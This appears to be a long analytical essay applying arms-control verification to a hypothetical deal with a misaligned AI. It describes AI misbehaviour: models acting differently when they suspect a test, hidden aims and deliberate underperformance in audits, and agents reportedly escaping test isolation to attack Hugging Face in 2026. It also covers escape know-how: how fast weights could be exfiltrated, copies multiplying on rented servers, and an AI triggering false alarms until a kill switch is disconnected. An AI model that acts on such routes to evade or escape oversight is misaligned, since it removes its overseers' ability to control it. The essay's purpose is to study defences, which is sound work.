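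*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured evaluation awareness by giving models about a thousand transcripts from 61 datasets and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. These results show how well models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they consider the possibility unprompted.

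To find out whether a model recognizes tests, researchers read the reasoning it writes before it acts and count how often it remarks that the situation looks like a test. In one experimental OpenAI training run, described in 2025, the rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, reported such remarks in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show which company's model was more aware of being tested.

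A count like this is hard to interpret even for a single model. The rise to 20.6 percent might mean that training made the model more suspicious, or only more likely to write its suspicions down. A fall would be just as ambiguous, and more worrying if it happened because the model had learned that such remarks attract attention.

Researchers therefore also test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models misbehaved less when they reasoned that they were in a test. Anthropic's researchers weakened patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. These effects were modest. They show that tests overstate how well models behave elsewhere by some unknown amount, but not that any model had a plan it was waiting to carry out.

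In February 2026, models' ability to recognize tests began to affect what outside testers were willing to conclude. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it often remarked on being in a test. It did this so often that, without much more work, the results would reveal little about whether the model was misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report*, published the same month by a large group of independent experts, concluded that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, which made testing before release less reliable.

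How much this matters depends on how reliably the AI recognises tests. Suppose an AI would break the rules whenever it did not realise it was in a test. If it recognised 90 percent of tests, a hundred independent tests would almost certainly catch it. If it recognised 99.9 percent, they would catch it about one time in ten. If every test contained the same giveaway, such as an email address that no real company would use, a hundred tests would be no better than one.

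However, the AI also needs to recognise real opportunities. If it treats every doubtful situation as a test, it will behave well in all of them. People can exploit this by making tests look more like ordinary work and ordinary work look a little more like a test. In the data-centre agreement, they could regularly stage unlogged connections and unguarded passwords, so that a real security lapse would look like another trap. This would not restrain a copy that had already escaped and could see that nobody was watching.

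### Models with a planted aim

Nobody can say how often tests miss a misaligned model, because nobody knows which released models have hidden aims. Researchers can instead give a model a hidden aim and ask other people to find it.

Anthropic ran an early version of this exercise in 2025. Four teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and three succeeded. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model as a customer might. Later that year Anthropic gave a similar task to an AI investigator, which succeeded in about 13 percent of single attempts. Pooling the results of many attempts raised this to 42 percent.

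In a December 2025 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on certain tests, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. A little extra training recovered the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

These exercises support the optimists on access, because the team that failed could only talk to the model. The company in the data-centre agreement would hold the weights and training data. But a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because it has a definite source in the training data. Researchers have also tried planting only a few kinds of aim. The success rates are well below the IAEA's standard for declared facilities, which is a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the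 most sensitive material.

A convincing experiment would use dozens of models, only some with hidden aims, and would not tell the auditors how many. It would have to report false alarms as well as successes. If one model in ten had a hidden aim, auditors who caught 90 percent of those models and wrongly accused 10 percent of the others would be wrong in half of their accusations. Some of the models should know that an audit is coming and have read about the auditors' methods, as the AI counterparty would have. Some should have picked up their aims as a side effect of ordinary training, although researchers would then need another way to know what those aims were.

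The most informative comparison would be between models that are good at recognising tests and models that are bad at it. If auditors still found nine in ten hidden aims in the most test-aware models, evaluation awareness would be much less of a worry. If their success rate fell steadily as awareness rose, a clean audit of a more capable AI would be weak evidence that it was complying, however many tests the auditors had run.

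## What each side gives away by being inspected

More access helps inspectors find violations, but even a party that is keeping its promises may want to keep them out. Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement, and the other side can use what they learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons.

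### Why an honest state might refuse

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, though rivals could often have kept the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why they didn't. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a state could let in enough inspectors to make cheating impossible to hide. In their model, two rational states would always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance.

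Real inspections reveal more than that, so a deal has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting what they learn than by keeping the deal.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Two states are dividing something worth 100, and inspectors catch secret arming with probability *p*. The inspected state would get 60 if it armed in secret successfully, nothing if the inspectors caught it, and 35 if it threw them out and armed openly. The inspecting state would get 50 from a war if it had learned nothing, and 50 + 20*p* if it could use what its inspectors had seen. The deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking it. To deter secret arming, it needs

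60 × (1 − *p*) + 50 + 20*p* ≤ 100, so *p* must be at least 25 percent.

To stop the inspected state from throwing the inspectors out, it needs

35 + 50 + 20*p* ≤ 100, so *p* can be at most 75 percent.

Both states would accept any value in between. But if the inspectors learned twice as much of military value, *p* would have to be at least 50 percent and at most 37.5 percent, so no level of inspection would be acceptable to both states, although both would still be better off without a war.

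Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Washington took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly afraid for his life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, so it was hard to tell from outside whether Saddam was protecting himself or hiding weapons.

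Governments with less to fear have also refused. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have revealed its weakness, which the head of its navy called "the bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships between the wars, because these took years to build in open shipyards and could be counted without inspectors.

### Three visits or seven

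The failure to ban underground nuclear tests in 1963 supports Coe and Vaynman only in part. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, compared with the 20 the United States suggested. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The worry had some basis, since Soviet missiles had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals the year before. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962 but would accept two or three a year at most. He believed an American negotiator had already hinted that two to four would be enough, which Kennedy denied. The Americans came down to seven in February 1963, and the two sides got no closer.

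Fear of spying explains why Moscow wanted few visits, but it hardly explains why Moscow could accept three and not five. Seven visits would not have given Washington much certainty either. If seismographs left 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a bomb, three random visits would have a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 percent chance.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, discusses the episode in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on AI treaties. He points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an overview of its diplomatic records, notes that even the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed. American opponents of a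 ban stressed that the Soviets could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice, and the opponents assumed it would work very well.

The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

### Managed access

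The standard remedy is managed access, which lets inspectors into a sensitive site but allows the host to hide whatever is irrelevant to the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of searching them all. If it keeps them away from something, it has to try to show its compliance in another way.

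American negotiators reached a similar compromise in the INF talks. They first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that the United States could not accept this itself, because Soviet inspectors could have visited American factories working on stealth technology. In the second round they asked for access to only one plant, which led to the monitors and the limited x-ray at Votkinsk. Information barriers restrict inspectors further, showing them only a green or red light.

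Managed access depends on finding some feature of the banned item that inspectors can check without learning the host's secrets. It also leaves a cheat somewhere to hide things. The convention's version has not really been tested, because no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third party that sees everything but reports only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's activities in Iraq would make that trust harder to establish.

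### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better technology can worsen the problem, even though it may also let inspectors learn more from less access. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare any AI training run above a certain size. To check this, monitors might want chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. From these they could also learn how quickly the other country could gather computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks were, and how its best laboratory organised its work.

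AI makes such side information more valuable. A series of short compliance reports might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially if combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The other side could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools. Daley expects a cautious state to assume the worst and release less data. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which critics in the other country would use to demand more access.

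In the worked example, the room for agreement depends on how much inspectors learn by accident for each improvement in detection. A tool that increased both equally would leave that room unchanged, but one that doubled only the accidental learning would remove it. Daley gives good reasons to worry about the second kind of tool, but no measurements. He asks for "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept.

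Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about treaties of this kind. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a government project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy, which are the conditions under which verification has worked in the past. This may be right for a huge training project, but not for a copy of an existing AI on a rented server.

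### Weights are evidence and control at once

A state that admits inspectors risks some of its secrets, but an AI that handed over its weights would give people control of itself. American monitors at Votkinsk, for example, could count Soviet missiles but had no control over them. The weights are also the best evidence people could have, because both repeated questioning and looking inside the model depend on them. But the same access would let people search for inputs that make the AI obey, find out the least it would accept in a deal, or retrain it to want something else.

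Managed access could help if someone devised a test that ran on the weights inside a sealed computer and reported only whether the AI was complying. Nobody knows how to write such a test for an AI's intentions, but most of the data-centre agreement does not need one. People could count chips, measure outgoing traffic, and compare a hash of the running weights with an agreed hash to show that nobody had retrained the model. These promises are the easiest to check, and checking them also reveals the least about the AI, little beyond whether it is keeping them.

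The exception is the promise to keep no undeclared copies. People could check it best with a list of every place a copy had ever been, but the same list would let them seize all the copies at once. Soviet missile lists could likewise be used to choose targets. Moscow could risk handing them over partly because no treaty required either side to reveal where its submarines were on patrol. A hidden copy would give the AI similar protection, but the agreement forbids it to keep one.

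As a substitute, people could leave an encrypted copy of the weights with several trustees, each holding part of the key. The copy could not run until enough trustees agreed, so it would pose little danger in the meantime, and the company could not alter or destroy it alone. But the AI would have to trust the trustees, and people would be preserving a system they know to be misaligned.

### Whether the AI could refuse

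An AI with copies that people cannot reach can refuse inspection. It would probably accept chip counts but refuse to reveal all its copies' addresses at once, since people could then seize the copies and cancel the deal. It might sell the addresses one at a time. This would limit its losses if people cheated, but it would expect less for each address as it had fewer copies left to bargain with.

An AI that exists only in the company's data centres can't refuse inspection, because the company already has its weights. The Allies likewise imposed inspectors on Germany after the First World War without its real consent, and Coe and Vaynman quote British and French officials who thought this supervision worked. But Germany was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go, and it began to rearm on a large scale some years after they left in 1927. Imposed inspection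 lasts only as long as the inspecting side stays stronger and keeps paying attention.

An AI in this position is probably not a party to an agreement about inspection, since it cannot grant or withhold access. It can still bargain over things that people cannot take by force. Holding the weights does not yet let anyone extract honest research from an unwilling model or find out where its other copies are hidden. On Pan's view that a deal only has to change what the AI does, an offer for either of these would count as a deal, while the inspections would be a condition that the company imposed.

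### How an AI could check people

Arms control treaties let each side inspect the other, but the AI counterparty could check on its fund and trustees only through information that people supplied. Its developers choose its training data, write its instructions and control what it sees. Lukas Finnveden notes in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that researchers also routinely test models in invented situations, so an AI offered a deal could reasonably suspect another test.

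This suspicion could lead an AI to refuse even genuine offers. Suppose an AI would lose 10 units of value by admitting a hidden aim, because people would retrain it, and would gain 100 from a genuine offer. It should accept only if at least one in ten such offers is genuine. If researchers had made more than nine fake offers for every real one, it should refuse them all.

Finnveden proposes three policies that companies could combine.

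- Companies would not lie to AIs about deals. This would cover offers to pay a model for evidence of its own misalignment, for its full effort on a test, or for safety research, and it would rule out experiments that closely imitate such offers.
- They would choose a particular string of characters and never tell a model anything false in a conversation that contained it. They would also strip the string out of whatever customers type.
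- They would compensate AIs that lost out by helping people, especially if people had deceived them. Finnveden admits there would be a ceiling. No company could fairly repay an AI for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world.

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research group Forethought, turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. Only a few administrators could use the special markers, and the company would log every use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter, and employees could report breaches without fear of retaliation. The company would keep the weights of every model it had deployed so that it could pay the models later. Forethought calls the draft a rough note that took a few days. The draft leaves open how the company could change the policy and how firmly each promise would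 bind it.

The public record could be better evidence than the company's promise. If a company announced its policy early, people would argue about it online, and those arguments would end up in later models' training data. Finnveden thinks a capable AI might recognise the arguments as genuine because so many would be hard to fake. An AI doing real research for the company would also need largely accurate beliefs about the world, which limits how much the company could falsify.

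Even so, these policies resemble a declaration more than an inspection. The compliance officer would work for the company, and the AI would see the quarterly reports only if the company showed them to it. Forethought considered publishing a hash of a secret string so that a model could check the string, but the model would need outside software to compute the hash, and the company could tamper with the software. Outside evaluators could audit the log, and people could let the AI choose the evaluator or the bank record to request. To deceive the AI, the company would then have to fake a consistent answer to a question it had not expected, although it would still control the channel that delivered the answer.

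An escaped copy could check on people much more easily. It could read the news, look up the foundation's accounts and write to the trustees without going through the company, in effect giving the AI its own national technical means. The data-centre agreement bans such copies, so the AI would give up its best way of checking people just as it began to depend on their promises.

### What testers would lose

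Honesty policies limit the tests people use to find misaligned models, but Finnveden thinks the loss is small for most tests. Companies can still give models false information about dangerous weapons or the company's security, and stage fake chances to escape, because none of these tests imitates an honest offer. They could also tell a model that some of what it has read on these subjects is false, without saying which parts. This would keep most of the benefit without strictly deceiving the model.

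The conflict is sharper for research that puts models in strange situations to see how they behave. Forethought considered several rules, including one that would require every model to keep the honesty policy in mind. Under that rule, researchers could not study a model that didn't know it was an AI, or one that believed it belonged to a reckless company. A constant reminder might also distract models from customers' questions and make them more suspicious in tests. Forethought therefore lets researchers create models that do not know the policy, as long as nobody makes those models false offers of cooperation.

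Finnveden also acknowledges that developers must sometimes test a model against every kind of lie, including false offers and misuse of the special string. They would first have to teach the model to expect such lies, and could not then use the string to reassure it. He expects that few models will need both the testing and the reassurance. The AI counterparty could be one of them, since people would want to make it promises it could believe while ensuring that outsiders could not win it over with false ones.

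He also judges some past experiments by his own standard. He advises against repeating one in which researchers drew confessions out of models with planted back doors and gave them nothing in return. He thinks the trial in which Greenblatt and Fish paid Claude to object set a good precedent, but the instructions contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. He suggests telling the model in future that some background may be inaccurate but that the specific promises are real.

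Researchers could still test how models respond to offers if they honoured them. At $100 a trial, a thousand trials would cost at most $100,000. For offers too large to pay every time, they could use a method from experimental economics, in which researchers tell participants in advance that they will carry out only a few of the participants' choices, picked at random. If they honoured a $1 million offer once in a thousand trials, it would cost about $1,000 a trial, and they would not have lied to the model.

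### Trials of access and honesty

Trials could measure how severe the trade-off is for an AI. One team would look for planted violations using only what the proposed access rules allow, such as chip counts, hashes, traffic totals and pass-or-fail verdicts. Another team would use the same material and the best available analysis tools to learn everything else it could about the model. For example, it might try to predict which instructions would make the model break its rules, or the smallest payment the model would accept. The organisers could check these predictions against the model itself.

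Daley wants these tests to include repeated queries and data from other sources, because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly to learn what foreign inspectors might discover. Scientists worked together for two decades to prepare the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban before governments agreed on the treaty. Daley thinks there will not be that much time with AI and recommends short rounds of testing that researchers can revise.

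A second trial could test the promises people make to models. Researchers would train two versions of a model, one of which had read an honesty policy and a record of promises the company had kept. Both versions would get the same genuine offers and the same safety tests. If the version that knew the policy accepted more offers and the tests still caught as many problems, companies would have little reason to keep making fake offers. If it also became much better at spotting tests, companies would have to decide how many missed problems they would accept in exchange for believable promises.

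## Whether detection comes in time, and what follows it

Inspectors may get all the access they need and still find a violation too late, or find it promptly and see nobody act on it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised the second problem in a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?" The debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that even near-certain detection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Negotiators should therefore study how a violator might escape punishment as well as detection.

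Iklé had little faith in most penalties for breaking a treaty, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. World opinion would do little damage because people forget quickly. An injured government might let sanctions lapse rather than put larger policies at risk over something already done. Military responses could be restorative, returning the injured side to the position it would have held without the treaty, or punitive, going beyond that. Iklé thought restorative responses were weak deterrents, because a cheat gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if somebody does. A punitive threat would deter better, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

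The obvious responses under the data-centre agreement would only undo the violation. If people found an undeclared copy on a rented server and deleted it, the AI would be no worse off than before it made the copy, so it might as well try again. To deter it, people would also have to take away something else, such as part of the fund.

### Eight kilograms and one month

The IAEA defines timely detection in numbers. Its inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal bomb parts, assuming the state has already built the workshops, practised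 with substitute metals and made every other component. The glossary's 2001 edition sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss.

| What the state starts with | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
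| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals roughly follow the manufacturing times, so inspectors check separated plutonium far more often than low-enriched uranium. The agency may allow itself more time in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) compared the first row with the history of the Hiroshima bomb. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last of its uranium parts in nine days or less, so 7 to 10 days seemed realistic. He was puzzled that the detection goal for the same metal was a month, since a state could finish its parts before inspectors were due. He thought both periods were far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the IAEA's staff to report to the agency's board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. Inspections were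 also less frequent than the goals required, because the agency was short of money and member governments resisted.

### Minutes instead of weeks

Breakout time is the time a party needs to go from a visible violation to a decisive advantage. People can deny the violator that advantage only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time.

This condition expresses the timing part of Nitze's standard as a sum. Detection of the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk easily met it. American satellites photographed the radar in 1983, and it was still unfinished four years later, so slow decisions in Washington did little harm. A state that took plutonium metal from a store and had everything else ready could finish a weapon weeks before other states detected the removal and responded.

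An AI could move much faster. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 10 billion bits a second could send it out of a data centre in about 13 minutes. Storing the weights less precisely can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, which would cut the time to just over three minutes, too short for a committee to meet.

Sending the weights out does not give the AI a decisive advantage, because the copy still needs chips, just as a state that takes plutonium from a store still has to build a bomb. Eight hidden copies that earned enough money to double their number every month would pass 8,000 in ten months. If they doubled every three days, they would take one month. Nobody has measured which rate is more realistic, although it largely determines how long people would have to respond if they missed the escape. Recovering a stolen file is also less useful than recovering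 stolen plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium to make sure they have all of it, but people who find one copy of the weights cannot tell whether the AI made others. The 13 minutes may therefore be their last chance to undo the violation completely.

People could lengthen that period more easily than they could speed up their own decisions. If the company limited the link to 1 billion bits a second, transferring the weights would take more than two hours, and at 10 million bits a second it would take nine days. The slower link could still carry text to thousands of customers at once, though not video. The limit would have to cover all twelve data centres together, because the AI could otherwise send a twelfth of the weights from each and finish in under a day. The limit would not stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk.

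A machine could also respond before any person did, for instance by cutting the link as soon as it detected too much traffic. But false alarms are a much bigger problem for fast automatic checks. The IAEA usually accepts up to a 5 percent chance that a statistical test will wrongly report missing material, which is tolerable when inspectors run the test a few times a year. At the same error rate, a test run every minute would raise about 26,000 false alarms a year at each site. Reducing that to one a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 500,000. An AI might also set off alarms on purpose until the staff raised the threshold or disconnected the switch.

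AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a similar dilemma between governments. It criticises a proposal under which the United States and China would each sabotage the other's attempts to dominate through AI. Rapid progress could leave a government too little time to notice a breakthrough, gather better evidence and act, but attacking early could hit a harmless project and start a conflict. People watching their own AI could act on much weaker evidence, because cutting a data centre's outside link for an hour does far less damage than attacking a foreign laboratory.

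### What a cheat stands to lose

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum Iklé wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1960, argued that the risk of detection deters only a violator who fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. A short calculation shows how much detection this requires. Suppose a cheat gains *G* if nobody catches it, and that if people do catch it, they take the gain back and impose a loss of *L*. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

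(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*,

which is negative only if *p* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the loss equals the gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 percent. If the loss is only a ninth of the gain, it has to exceed 90 percent.

This assumes that people find the violation in time to take the gain back. If they find it too late, the cheat keeps *G* and risks only *L*, so *p* has to exceed *G* ÷ *L*. This is Cankaya's condition for deterring a hidden cheat.

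| Loss if caught | Detection needed if people can take back the gain | Detection needed if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the gain | 20% | 25% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | Even 100% is not enough |
| A ninth of the gain | 90% | Even 100% is not enough |

Deterrence also depends on the cheat believing that people will act. Suppose an AI stood to lose four times what it could gain by cheating. If it were certain that people would respond to a detected violation, a chance of detection above 20 percent would deter it. If it expected them to respond to only one detected violation in four, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80 percent. If it expected a response to one in five or fewer, no amount of inspection would deter it.

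As the AI counterparty's escaped copies find their own income and chips, everything it could lose under the data-centre agreement becomes less valuable to it. It may not mind losing the copies left behind if the escaped ones pursue the same goals. Once people can no longer take away anything it cares about, *L* is zero. The required chance of detection therefore rises as the AI becomes more independent, even if the inspectors are as good as ever. People might slow this by offering the AI things it could not easily get by escaping, such as legal permission to run.

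### How detected violations ended

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials said that Russia had tested it from a fixed launcher over distances well above the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres, and from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each kind of test could be legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a banned missile. The United States made the accusation public in July 2014. Russia denied it, and American inspectors could not check because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile in the banned range about two weeks later. This was a restorative response in Iklé's sense, but Russia kept its missiles.

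North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, gave sanctions much of the credit for North Korea's change of course. The freeze lasted about eight years. In late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and exploded a nuclear bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the IAEA concluded that its declaration was false.

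Detection had come early enough in that case, but governments never found a response that lasted. Before the collapse, Roberts noted that treaty members in the Middle East had shown little interest in North Korea's violation, and East Asian members little in Iraq's. Countries may not help punish a violation that does not threaten them. The equivalent problem for an escaped AI would be a government that saw no reason to shut down a copy on its territory because the copy was a paying customer.

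In the most recent case, the IAEA's board found in June 2025 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material, according to the agency report reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and at the end of June the agency decided to withdraw them all for their safety. In September Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for restarting inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November.

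A second war began in February 2026. In June the IAEA said that a new memorandum between Washington and Tehran required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

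Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. This stock contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The 2001 goal for such material was to detect a loss within a month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not checked it for about 17 months. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, but this is not evidence that Iran has done so.

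The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be working. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head saw no sign in October that Iran had tried to repair its damaged sites. The attacks therefore probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they left inspectors unable to measure it. They also prevented the first visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the next day. Libnanews reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

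A company that switched off all twelve data centres after finding a breach would face a similar trade-off. The shutdown would slow the AI, but the company would lose the running copies it could question or watch for contact with copies outside.

### Nine days in July

The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 gives some idea of how long people take to notice AI agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated for a test, attacked the platform over three days. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage.

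| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | 11 July | 0 |
| The attack ends | 13 July | 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | 26 August | 46 |

OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it suspected them, but the attack had ended a week earlier. Nine days is nearly a thousand times as long as it would take to send a terabyte of weights out over a fast link.

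The comparison may make detection look slower than it would be, since a company that knew its AI was misaligned would presumably watch it more closely. But it may instead make detection look too fast, because Hugging Face was a victim with its own reasons to notice and report a break-in, whereas a copy that quietly paid for a rented server would harm nobody who might complain. We also can't infer a typical delay from one incident, or learn from it about violations that nobody has yet discovered.

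### Growth that outruns the bargain

Goldstein argues that people could not trust an AI to keep a bargain if they expected it to become much stronger, even if both sides knew everything about each other's strength. Faster inspections would not solve this problem, because the AI could always demand better terms once it was stronger, and people would know this when they signed.

A version of his argument with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of them and give the winner the rest. People have an even chance of winning now, but the AI is improving, and from next year their chance will be 10 percent. If they fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. If they wait, the AI can threaten a war it would probably win, so from next year they can count on only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a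 year. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first year, they would end up with 1 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.72. The AI could promise them half of everything for all ten years, which would be better for both sides than a war, but people would have no reason to think it would keep that promise.

An AI that expects people to attack before it grows stronger also has a reason to strike first. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival could gain an advantage.

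Goldstein expects AI to produce unusually large and sudden shifts in power. More data and computing power make models steadily better, some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve their successors. Gradual shifts are less dangerous because the sides can adjust their bargain as they go. He therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. In the worked example, if a cap kept people's chance of winning at 45 percent after the first year, they could get as much as 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24 by waiting, compared with the 4 they could expect from fighting, so there would be a peaceful bargain they had reason to accept.

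A cap would also help with deterrence by keeping the AI dependent on things that people can take away, but it would be hard to agree on. Goldstein expects an AI to want to improve itself whatever its goals are, and he points out that any compromise allowing some improvement also allows some shift in power. An agreement about an off-switch has the same problem, since accepting an off-switch makes the AI weaker.

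People would also have to verify the cap. Counting chips might reveal a large training run, but not a better method that got more out of the same chips. The company would have to stop using the AI for AI research, which is some of the most valuable work it does. The cap would not hold back other companies' AIs. That could help people if those AIs were on their side, but it would give the capped AI a reason to escape before the others overtook it. Goldstein's argument covers only AIs with roughly human-level power, so a cap would have to take effect before the AI had moved far beyond that.

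### Timing a response

Companies could measure their response times in advance with unannounced drills. One team could send a terabyte of random data, about the size of the weights, out of a working data centre without warning the operators. Observers would record when the first alarm sounded, when somebody with authority decided what to do, and when the link closed. The slowest responses would matter more than the average, because an AI could choose to act on a holiday weekend. If nearly all drills ended within two hours, a limit of 1 billion bits a second would be just low enough to keep the full terabyte from getting out. If some took nine days, as in the Hugging Face case, the limit would have to be about 10 million.

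The drills should include the people who would decide how to respond in a real incident. An engineer may see the alarm at once but still wait for an executive who does not want to disconnect paying customers over a possible software fault. Organisers should therefore include false alarms and record how often the company shuts down a site unnecessarily. They could also test whether agreeing on the response in advance, such as cutting the outside link before investigating, shortens the delay.

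A separate exercise would be needed to test how quickly investigators can find a copy that has already left. Organisers could place a harmless program on a rented server under an invented customer's name and time the search. To estimate how quickly such a copy might multiply, researchers could give an AI agent a small budget in a sealed simulation of the cloud market and measure how much computing power it acquired each week. If investigators usually needed three months and the simulated copies doubled every month, there would be eight times as many by the time anyone found the first. If they doubled every three days, there would in theory be about a billion times as many, but the world's supply of chips would limit their growth long before that.

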